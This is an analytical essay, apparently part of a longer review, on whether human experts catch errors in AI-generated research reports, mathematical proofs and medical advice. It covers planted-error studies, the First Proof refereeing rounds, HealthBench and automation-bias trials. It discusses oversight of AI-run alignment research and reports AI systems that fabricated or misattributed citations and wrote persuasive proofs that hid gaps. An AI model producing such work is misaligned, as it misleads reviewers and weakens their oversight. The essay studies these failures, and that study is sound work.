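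A second specialist for each report would not necessarily have helped. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, annotators from even a slightly different specialism were slower and made more errors. As second annotators, they often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. The increase in errors so close to the annotators' own fields fits the removal hypothesis, but the pilot was informal and Huang and colleagues give no counts.

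### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Huang and colleagues based their planted errors on a catalogue of mistakes that AI systems had made in a pilot study, so the kinds of error are realistic. The individual errors may not be realistic, because each came from editing one sentence, which took little knowledge of the field. When AI systems make their own errors in research reports or mathematical proofs, those errors can involve a whole chain of reasoning.

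One genuine error in an AI report was the claim that some researchers had proposed training reward models to judge long texts. The paper cited for this claim did describe another team's work that way, and DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim. A human annotator checked the other team's paper and found that it had used existing language models as judges and had not trained a reward model. Editing a sentence in the report would not create this kind of error, in which the sentence agrees with its source but the source is wrong.

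Planted errors can also be harder to notice than real ones. If an edit swaps two citations, the science in the sentence is still correct. A specialist reading for substance may not check which team found what, and one who misses the swap might still catch a false scientific conclusion.

The difficulty also depends on who plants the errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too easy to be a useful test, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information that a reader would need. The best system then caught 71. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported every measure they used. Litvak says that nobody knows how closely planted errors match real ones.

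A planted-error study is therefore better for comparing evaluators or procedures on the same material than for estimating how many real errors experts miss. So the rise from 60.8% to 90.9% is informative, but neither figure alone is much use for predicting how well a specialist will check the next AI report.

### Will errors in AI research be harder to spot?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that reviewers will find errors harder to spot in AI-generated research than in human research. They focus mainly on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Developers may soon rely on AI agents to do much of this work and to assess whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

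Their most convincing reason is Wen and colleagues' finding that training on human approval leaves in place the errors that evaluators miss. Human researchers also want reviewers' approval, but training has not shaped their whole way of thinking around it.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no human would, in places where reviewers don't think to look. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. But strange mistakes can be easier to notice. In Kim's study, scientists agreed with each other more often about which AI criticisms were wrong than about which human ones were. Three weaknesses accounted for most of the AI systems' incorrect criticisms: poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of long documents and exaggerating minor problems. Reviewers can learn to look for such common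 weaknesses. This is only indirect evidence, because the AI criticisms came in a fixed format with quotations, which made them easier to check.

AI-generated studies may also share mistakes. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is about 10%. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not notice the shared assumption.

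The evidence on how much AI systems have in common is mixed. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and found that two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Yet Litvak's systems caught far more errors together than any one did alone, although running the same model three times added nothing. Using models from several developers may therefore reduce the overlap, but it can't remove mistakes they all learned from the same literature.

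Bowkis and colleagues add that agents will produce more research than people can read carefully. This is already a problem, since Huang's specialists could check only a sample of each report's claims. Bowkis and colleagues also predict that some research by more capable systems may eventually depend on arguments that no human can follow.

Bowkis and colleagues concede several good reasons to doubt that AI research will be worse overall. Many current AI errors are easy to catch. Human researchers also make lasting shared mistakes, as when nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment research can't rely on later experiments, because the test that exposes a mistaken safety assessment may be the release of a dangerous model. This argument is persuasive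 for alignment but doesn't apply to subjects where a failed experiment does little harm.

AI tools may also improve reviewing faster than AI authors make it harder. In Huang's study, specialists became much better at rejecting false claims when an agent gathered evidence for them to use. But the errors in those claims came from simple edits, not from a system trained to satisfy reviewers like them.

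Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team uses an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would measure how well reviewers detect deliberately hidden errors, but their central claim concerns accidental ones. Testing that claim directly would require human and AI studies of questions whose answers later became known. Reviewers would assess the studies without knowing who had written them, and researchers would compare how many wrong conclusions the reviewers accepted from humans and from AI.

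## First Proof: mathematicians refereeing AI proofs

In the First Proof project, experts judged errors that AI systems had made on their own, not errors that researchers had planted. Three times in 2026, the academic mathematicians who organised the project set problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the solutions. Other mathematicians then assessed the AI systems' proofs. They had an advantage over referees of new results because somebody already knew the answer.

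### February: ten lemmas and no grading scheme

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research, each with a human proof of roughly five pages or less. Most were lemmas, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. They released the questions on 5 February and kept their answers encrypted until 13 February. They set no formal grading scheme. A question can have several valid proofs, so a human expert had to assess each answer.

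Mathematicians discussed the answers on a public message board instead. The AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, but some proposed proofs were nearly impossible to vet. Scientific American reported that several submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked, which made it hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done.

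OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and at first believed that its proof for Problem 2 was probably correct. The problem, from representation theory, asks whether there is always a single function that works for a whole family of integrals. Within a week OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) attributes the change to the organisers' official commentary and to further analysis by other mathematicians. It does not identify the flaw or the people who first checked the proof.

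It is therefore unclear whether a specialist ever approved the proof. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said that Problems 4 and 6 came from fields familiar to many of the team, and OpenAI still considers those two proofs likely to be correct. If the people who checked Problem 2 worked in other fields, the mistake is weak evidence about how well experts judge proofs. If they were specialists in representation theory, then experts accepted an incorrect proof, and the mistake came to light only because other people examined it.

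Google DeepMind entered two versions of an AI agent called Aletheia and asked mathematicians to judge its answers. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung et al., 2026) reports that, on each of six problems, most of the experts consulted rated at least one answer correct. The experts were unanimous on five of these problems and split five to two on Problem 8.

Problem 8 asks whether a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces can always be smoothed without losing a geometric property. Three outside specialists approved Aletheia's proof before the deadline. A mathematician at Google then expressed reservations, so Feng and colleagues sought more opinions and ended up with seven, from four specialists and three mathematicians in neighbouring fields. Three of the specialists and two of the other mathematicians called the proof correct, while one specialist and one mathematician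 from a neighbouring field called it incomplete.

None of the seven found an error. Most thought parts of the proof were vague, and the dissenters worried most about a step that extends the smoothing from the surface's corners along its edges. The seven disagreed about whether a proof with a step this sketchy counted as "publishable after minor revisions", the standard that Feng and colleagues had adopted.

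The size of the panel affected how much disagreement was visible. If Feng and colleagues had picked three of these seven experts at random, there would have been a 29% chance that all three approved the proof. With two experts, the chance that both approved it would have been 48%. Problem 10 had only two reviewers. Feng and colleagues sought extra opinions when the experts felt less confident, so the unanimous verdicts on the other problems may be well founded, but a larger panel might have included a dissenter on those problems too.

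Aletheia's other version made a clearer mistake on Problem 7. Its argument relied on a quantity called the Euler characteristic being even whenever a space has a certain kind of symmetry. This is true if the space is finite in a suitable sense, but the proof did not show that the space was. An AI check had marked the solution as fixable and passed on a revised version, which the experts judged critically flawed. The organisers had described the same fallacy in their official comments on the problem.

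### June: thirty referees and 39 proofs

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees, three for each of ten new problems. Outside contributors supplied the problems and human proofs of up to eight pages. An expert had also refereed each human proof.

The organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times and combine their work. ProofCouncil, led from ETH Zurich, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem, so the referees had 39 submissions to judge.

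The submissions carried random animal names in place of the systems' names. Two or three referees graded each one during a two-day meeting at Harvard. They could ask one another to clarify a mathematical point but had to reach their own verdicts. Each referee wrote about three or four reports, which allowed roughly half a day for each, far longer than Humanity's Last Exam expected its reviewers to spend.

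Referees could give a proof one of four grades. A proof was essentially flawless if it had at most stylistic problems. It needed minor revisions if its errors were easy to correct, and major revisions if it had a flaw that would take significant work to fix. Referees were to reject a proof if its strategy was not clearly salvageable. To separate minor from major revisions, the organisers told referees to consider whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without checking the correction.

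The editors then combined the reports into a single decision on each submission.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

If the first two grades count as passes, 17 submissions passed and 22 failed. Some of Momus's failures may have had technical causes, since its developers reported that timeouts had corrupted the run.

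### How often the referees disagreed

According to the editors' summaries, the referees agreed on the grade for 22 of the 39 submissions and split between adjacent grades on two. The summaries do not include every referee's grade for the other 15.

In one case, two referees disagreed about ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1. One asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other called the proof essentially flawless, though they found an outline of the strategy "at best misleading" and possibly false. They did not count this as a mathematical error because nothing in the proof depended on the outline.

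Referees who gave the same grade did not always report the same problems. For example, two referees asked for major revisions to ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10. One thought an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it, while the other pointed out that part of a definition was missing and several calculations were unjustified. The summaries merge the referees' comments, so they don't show how often one referee found an error that another missed.

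The other split was over ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8, which concerns matroids. A matroid abstracts the pattern of dependence among a set of vectors. In ordinary geometry, replacing each subspace with the one perpendicular to it reverses which subspaces contain which. A line inside a plane, for example, becomes a plane that contains a line. Some matroids have a similar reversal on their flats, which play the role of subspaces. The problem is to determine whether such a reversal extends to a larger collection of objects called tropical linear subspaces.

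The answer is yes. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who contributed the problem, thought a capable AI system would probably guess this and construct the extended map. They expected it to have more trouble verifying that the map always produces an object of the right kind, and gave it a 40% to 50% chance of doing so clearly and correctly.

ProofCouncil's proof depended on the assertion that one of its equations describes a flag (a nested sequence) of valuated matroids. ProofCouncil presented this as a known result and cited two sources, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the assertion was probably true and spent a long time looking for ways to prove it. They agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

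They therefore agreed about what was missing but debated whether to reject the submission or ask for major revisions. That depended on whether someone could fill the gap without abandoning the strategy, which nobody could settle by rereading the submission. The editors rejected it. The disagreement would not have mattered to a developer who needs only a label of correct or incorrect.

### Where ProofCouncil's AI critic went wrong

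Before returning a proof, ProofCouncil submits it to an AI critic, which was also based on GPT-5.5 Pro. The critic accepted the flawed answer to Problem 8, as Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, describe. They later gave the submission to GPT-5.5 Pro again in three stages:

1. With only the submission, the model partly identified the weak point but asked for minor revisions.
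2. After seeing the human proof, it asked for major revisions and recognised that a substantial part was missing.
3. After seeing the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the central assertion had no proof and that the cited sources did not support it.

The model could follow the experts' objection but had not found it on its own. Its final agreement is weak evidence that the referees were right, because a model may defer to experts whose verdict it has just read.

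The critic made the opposite mistake on Problem 3, which was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality always holds. It rejected every version of ProofCouncil's answer, yet all three referees recommended only minor revisions. The answer covered only some probabilities. The human solution was also incomplete, which probably made the referees more willing to accept a partial result. The critic could not have determined from the problem statement alone how complete an answer had to be.

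These mistakes are a reason to be cautious about results that only AI systems have graded. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their system, Ansatz, passed all ten June problems. One was a geometry problem on which none of the four official systems had made substantial progress. An AI verifier accepted nine full solutions, and a partial answer to Problem 3 counted as the tenth pass. Jiang and colleagues distinguish these verdicts from expert validation.

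### What disappears from the grading benchmark

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned the June reports into a test for AI proof checkers. They removed one system, almost certainly Momus, whose proofs each contained many errors, leaving 29 submissions. They then kept only those that every referee had either called essentially flawless or judged to need major revisions. Of the remaining 16, 13 were flawed and three were correct.

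The editors' decisions on the 29 submissions suggest which ones are missing. The benchmark has 13 flawed proofs, the same number that the editors failed, so Barkallah and colleagues must have counted both rejections and major revisions as flawed.

| Editors' decision | Submissions from the three remaining systems | Kept in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Major revisions or reject | 13 | 13 |
| Minor revisions | 11 | 0 |
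| Essentially flawless | 5 | 3 |

On this reading, the disputed answer to Problem 8 stayed in because both grades its referees considered were failing grades. Nearly all the missing submissions had passed. They include two of the five proofs that the editors called essentially flawless, presumably because at least one referee gave each a lower grade. The referees therefore probably split on at least four submissions rather than two.

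The rule also removed submissions on which the referees agreed. For at least six of the 11 proofs in the middle row, every referee had asked for minor revisions, meaning the proof was sound but had missing citations, confusing notation or other small faults. A useful proof checker must accept such proofs, and this benchmark doesn't test whether it does. A checker that called every proof flawed would be correct on about 81% of the 16, compared with 45% of the 29.

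Barkallah and colleagues mainly measure whether a checker finds the 24 errors that the referees described. In a single run, their method found 66% of them, and 77% of its objections matched an error on the referees' list. They count the other 23% as false alarms because they assume that the referees found every error. If the method found a real gap that all the referees of a proof had missed, its correct objection would count as a false alarm. Specialists would have to examine the unmatched objections to find out whether this happened.

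### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten more problems whose human solutions ran up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymous answers, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In June a single grade had covered all three, so a request for minor revisions could mean either a small mathematical error or a correct proof that failed to credit earlier work.

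The organisers also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. According to Jiang and colleagues, two or three referees scored each submission from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by an overlapping team, adds that a blank or openly partial answer scored 0 and that the pass mark was 0.5.

As a simplified example of the penalty, suppose that a proof earns 1 point if the referees accept it and loses 1 if they reject it, and that they accept every correct proof. A system should then submit a proof only if it thinks the proof is more than 50% likely to be correct, whereas with no penalty it should always submit.

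The incentive weakens if referees sometimes accept wrong proofs. Let *f* be the share of wrong proofs that they accept. The chance of acceptance is then *p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, and submitting pays whenever

*p* > (0.5 − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

If referees accept 20% of wrong proofs, the threshold falls from 50% to 37.5%. If they accept half, a system gains on average by submitting any proof that has some chance of being correct. The penalty therefore discourages wrong proofs that referees can recognise, but does much less to discourage persuasive ones.

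ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, passed nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own passed seven. Anthropic's Siege and an academic system called MerLean passed seven between them. Humanize passed none. It was the only entrant built on an open-weight model, which First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) identifies as Kimi K3. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

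Siege left five problems blank, so it evidently could decline to answer. It passed three or four of the five it attempted, while GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and passed seven. These numbers are too small to show whether Siege was good at choosing which problems to skip. Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia to withhold doubtful answers because experts have little time to check proofs and many would rather receive fewer wrong ones.

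Separate scores also showed that correctness had improved faster than presentation. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition. First Proof's announcement does not mention any changes to referee verdicts from earlier rounds.

### Why flawed proofs are hard to reject

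The June referees repeatedly saw AI systems treat routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. The detail in the routine steps can make the whole proof look careful. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, told The FAS Current, a Harvard publication, that this unevenness gave some answers an unusual "texture".

The danger is greatest for a referee who checks only part of a proof. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, one of them false, and the referee has time to check ten. A referee who chooses steps at random finds the false one 25% of the time. If the AI adds 40 correct but trivial steps, the chance falls to 12.5%. A specialist who knows which step should be difficult can start there, so the extra length does much less to hide the error.

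A citation can hide the fact that a proof skips the difficult step. On Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such statement. All three referees noticed this. On Problem 3, GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both relied on two lemmas that the cited sources do not appear to contain. The UCLA harness used GPT-5.5 Pro as its base model, so its similar argument was not independent support for GPT-5.5 Pro's proof.

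A misquoted theorem can be harder to notice than an invented one. GPT-5.5 Pro presented its answer to Problem 5, which concerns an equation with random noise, as a complete proof. The proof cited a result as true everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that it can fail on a set of cases with probability zero. The problem's main difficulty lay in those cases. The editors thought a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate, but all three specialists rejected the proof. This fits the removal hypothesis, although no non-experts refereed the proof for comparison.

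Clear writing was a poor guide to correctness. The referees found GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 8 generally lucid, but its most important step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. The UCLA harness's answer to Problem 6 was essentially flawless, though one referee found it hard to check line by line. Its answer to Problem 7 was correct but so long and badly written that the referees agreed it was unfit to publish.

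A proof can also be valid but answer the wrong question. Schmitt and colleagues collected 30 open problems from researchers, who returned comments on 21 of ProofCouncil's answers. Two answers correctly solved an easier version of the problem. ProofCouncil's critic is unlikely to catch such a mistake because it works from the same reading of the question, whereas the person who posed the problem knows what they meant to ask.

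Familiarity with earlier drafts may make an evaluator more lenient. While ProofCouncil worked on Problem 10 in June, a critic that had followed the previous versions accepted the proof seven times. A fresh critic rejected it each time, and the human referees later asked for major revisions. Nobody tested whether mathematicians become lenient in the same way, but this result is a good reason to give a proof to someone who did not help develop it.

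Despite these difficulties, the June referees failed 22 of the 39 submissions, including proofs with invented theorems, false lemmas and subtle misquotations. They had about half a day per report and problems in their own fields, and many developers who buy expert labels offer neither. The referees also had help that won't exist for a new result, because at least some of them knew the human solution and two of the Momus submissions tried to prove the opposite of the known answer.

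The reports can't show how many errors the referees missed in the 17 submissions that passed. Computer-checked versions of those proofs could reveal gaps that every referee overlooked. Without such checks, the gaps could easily go unnoticed, because human proofs already establish most of the results and nobody is likely to find a counterexample that prompts them to recheck the AI's argument.

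## Physicians: disagreement and acceptance of wrong AI advice

The First Proof referees could usually point to the step where a proof failed, but physicians judging medical advice often can't point to anything so definite, because the right advice may depend on details the patient left out or on how much risk seems acceptable. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, has physicians write down what a good answer should contain and uses those criteria as the standard.

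### How HealthBench scores an answer

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped OpenAI create 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: a reply gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the anticoagulant warfarin after a missed one.

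GPT-4.1 marks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the reply's points divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a conversation has two criteria worth 7 and 5 points, and a third worth −8 for dangerous advice. A reply that meets only the first scores 7/12, or 58%. A reply that meets all three scores 4/12, or 33%, because the dangerous advice subtracts 8 points from the 12 it earned.

Most criteria apply to a single conversation. Another 34, called consensus criteria, cover important behaviour that recurs across conversations, and at least two physicians had to validate each one. But physicians who agree that a reply should tell a patient to go to hospital can still disagree about whether a particular reply did so clearly enough.

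### How often physicians agree

OpenAI tested this by having physicians do the grader's job. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a consensus criterion. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians judged the same reply against the same criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

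Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. If the two physicians in each pair were equally strict, when one marked a criterion as unmet, the other agreed only about half the time. OpenAI reports a lower range for agreement, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives the rarer "unmet" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones.

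Such disagreement is common in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached 75% concordance on breast biopsies but only 48% on borderline ones. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes a test of emergency-room reasoning in which physicians gave a final diagnosis exactly the same score 52.6% of the time.

GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more than they agree with one another. Agnoli and colleagues measured this on 3,000 judgements and found scores of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 with physicians and 0.681 for physicians with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is the better judge, because a grader that always gave the most common opinion would also agree with individual physicians more often than they agree with each other, even if that opinion was wrong.

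### What the unexplained 82% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in the physicians' verdicts into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Differences between replies, and physicians' reactions to particular replies |

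The last row includes differences between the replies as well as any unexplained disagreement between physicians, because the analysis has no separate term for the reply. For example, if one reply tells a patient to call an ambulance and another does not, two physicians who agree completely may both give the first reply a different verdict from the second.

By a rough calculation, disagreement over particular replies accounts for about 58% of all variation in the verdicts, and differences between replies that both physicians recognised account for another 23% or so. Two verdicts on the same case differ about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 58%.

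The small share for physicians means developers can't solve the problem by removing a few harsh or careless graders. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

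Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant details, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the medical evidence was uncertain, they disagreed in only 13.4% of cases. That may be because the criteria for such cases often concern whether a reply admits the uncertainty, and physicians can agree on that without agreeing on the answer. Adding the missing details should reduce disagreement, much as with the badly posed questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but most of it would remain because this factor explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

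Nobody knows how much of the rest is random, because no physician judged the same case twice. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reread borderline biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Larger panels would help a lot if HealthBench's physicians are similarly inconsistent, but would only show which view is more common if the physicians consistently hold different views.

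### Physicians editing model answers

OpenAI also had physicians write replies to HealthBench conversations, either from scratch or starting from a model's reply. The replies written from scratch scored lower than the models' own, both for the models of September 2024 and for GPT-4.1 and o3 in April 2025. Physicians who started from a model's reply improved on the September models but not on the April ones.

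The experiment doesn't show that physicians had become poor judges, because someone who can't write a better reply may still recognise a bad one. But editing requires judgement too, and the newer replies still had room for improvement. On the full test, o3 scored only 0.60, so its replies fell well short of the criteria physicians had written. The editors either overlooked these faults or didn't consider them faults. Physicians often disagree, so the second explanation probably accounts for some of the gap.

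GPT-4.1 scored the comparison using criteria written by physicians. As with GPQA, such a standard can show that models surpass individual experts, but not that they surpass the profession that set it. The format may also have favoured the models. About 70% of the criteria Agnoli and colleagues used reward a reply for including something, which favours thoroughness. OpenAI also acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies.

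Physicians still scored lower than GPT-5.4 when they had unlimited time and web access. On HealthBench Professional, a harder test of clinical work from April 2026, they scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians.

For OpenAI's later *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote replies without AI, and a separate panel rated them directly against models' replies. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and found that it less often missed warning signs or a need for referral. This result makes it less likely that the models' lead comes only from oddly chosen criteria. But the comparison still measures physicians' approval, and OpenAI uses physicians' feedback to improve its models. If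 physicians regularly overlook some kind of error, neither the criteria nor the panel would reveal it.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

Physicians who use an AI system's advice can repeat its mistakes. The tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 27 radiologists, who sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

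*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar experiment. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI system that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | The same scans with a false AI finding |
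|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience made almost no difference to the mammogram readers when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still misjudged over half the scans. On the brain scans, false findings didn't change how often the very experienced readers called a scan unremarkable. But each group made only 30 of these readings, so this is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers from false findings.

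Dratsch and colleagues did not compare AI-aided reading with unaided reading, as noted in Diagnostic Imaging. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy while wrong ones lowered it, and the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 scans even without AI.

### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Language models explain their answers, which could make their mistakes easier to catch or more persuasive. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The trial randomly assigned them either the original recommendations or versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations,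 according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. Participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Since only half the cases in the flawed set contained errors, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, its leading diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the flawed ones. The published summary does not compare junior and senior physicians, so it is unclear whether seniority protects against a language model's errors as it partly did with scans.

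Explaining AI advice does not reliably keep physicians from accepting it when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites work in which explanations that contained errors made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

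### Cardiologists who caught the errors

A trial with real patient records gave a more favourable result. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a medical system based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. Subspecialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

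The cardiologists reported invented or misread information in eight cases. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, and withdrew the statement when the cardiologist questioned it. In another exchange, AMIE concluded that one of two conflicting measurements of heart function must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the patient's chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between tests.

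These cardiologists had a good chance of catching AMIE's mistakes because they had the original scans and recordings as well as the written reports, while AMIE had only the reports. But the count of eight includes only the mistakes that a cardiologist noticed. Any that nobody noticed could be among the errors in the remaining 13.1%.

The contrast with the Pakistani trial also partly reflects how often the advice was wrong. O'Sullivan and colleagues left AMIE's errors as they were, and the cardiologists saw few of them. Planting errors in half the cases shows how physicians respond to bad advice, but not whether an AI system helps them on balance.

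### Failing to see an error and giving up a correct view

A physician can reach a wrong verdict by missing the problem, or by seeing it and then deferring to the AI. Most of these studies recorded only the final verdict, so they can't distinguish between the two.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study how AI affects what readers look at. Ten breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. Despite their experience, their median detection rate on the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark fell from 71% to 39%.

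The readers' eyes settled on the image slightly less often in these cases, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. They may have searched less thoroughly, but such a small change seems unlikely to explain why their detections fell by nearly half. Some readers probably looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Others may have looked at one without noticing it, as radiologists did with the gorilla.

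The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall patients in general. On 14 scans where the AI raised a false alarm, they correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with AI, up from 21% without it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers think people may find it easier to dismiss an AI's false alarms than to make up for its misses. A control group that read the scans twice without AI would have shown whether the AI caused either change.

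The clearest evidence about giving up a correct view comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After recording an answer, the physicians saw one from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. CORA's mistakes were its own, not planted. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

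| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. When CORA was wrong, they gave a wrong final answer in 61 of 92 decisions. They had given up a correct answer in 17 of these, but in the other 44 they were already wrong before they saw CORA's answer, so lack of knowledge was a bigger problem on these questions than giving up correct answers. Like the specialists who checked AI research reports, the physicians corrected no errors when they and the AI were both wrong.

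Those specialists did better than if they had copied their AI agent, but the dermatologists would have done better by copying CORA, which was right 87.5% of the time. *AI Consilium* describes a similar pattern in trials of GPT-4 and later systems, where physicians with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

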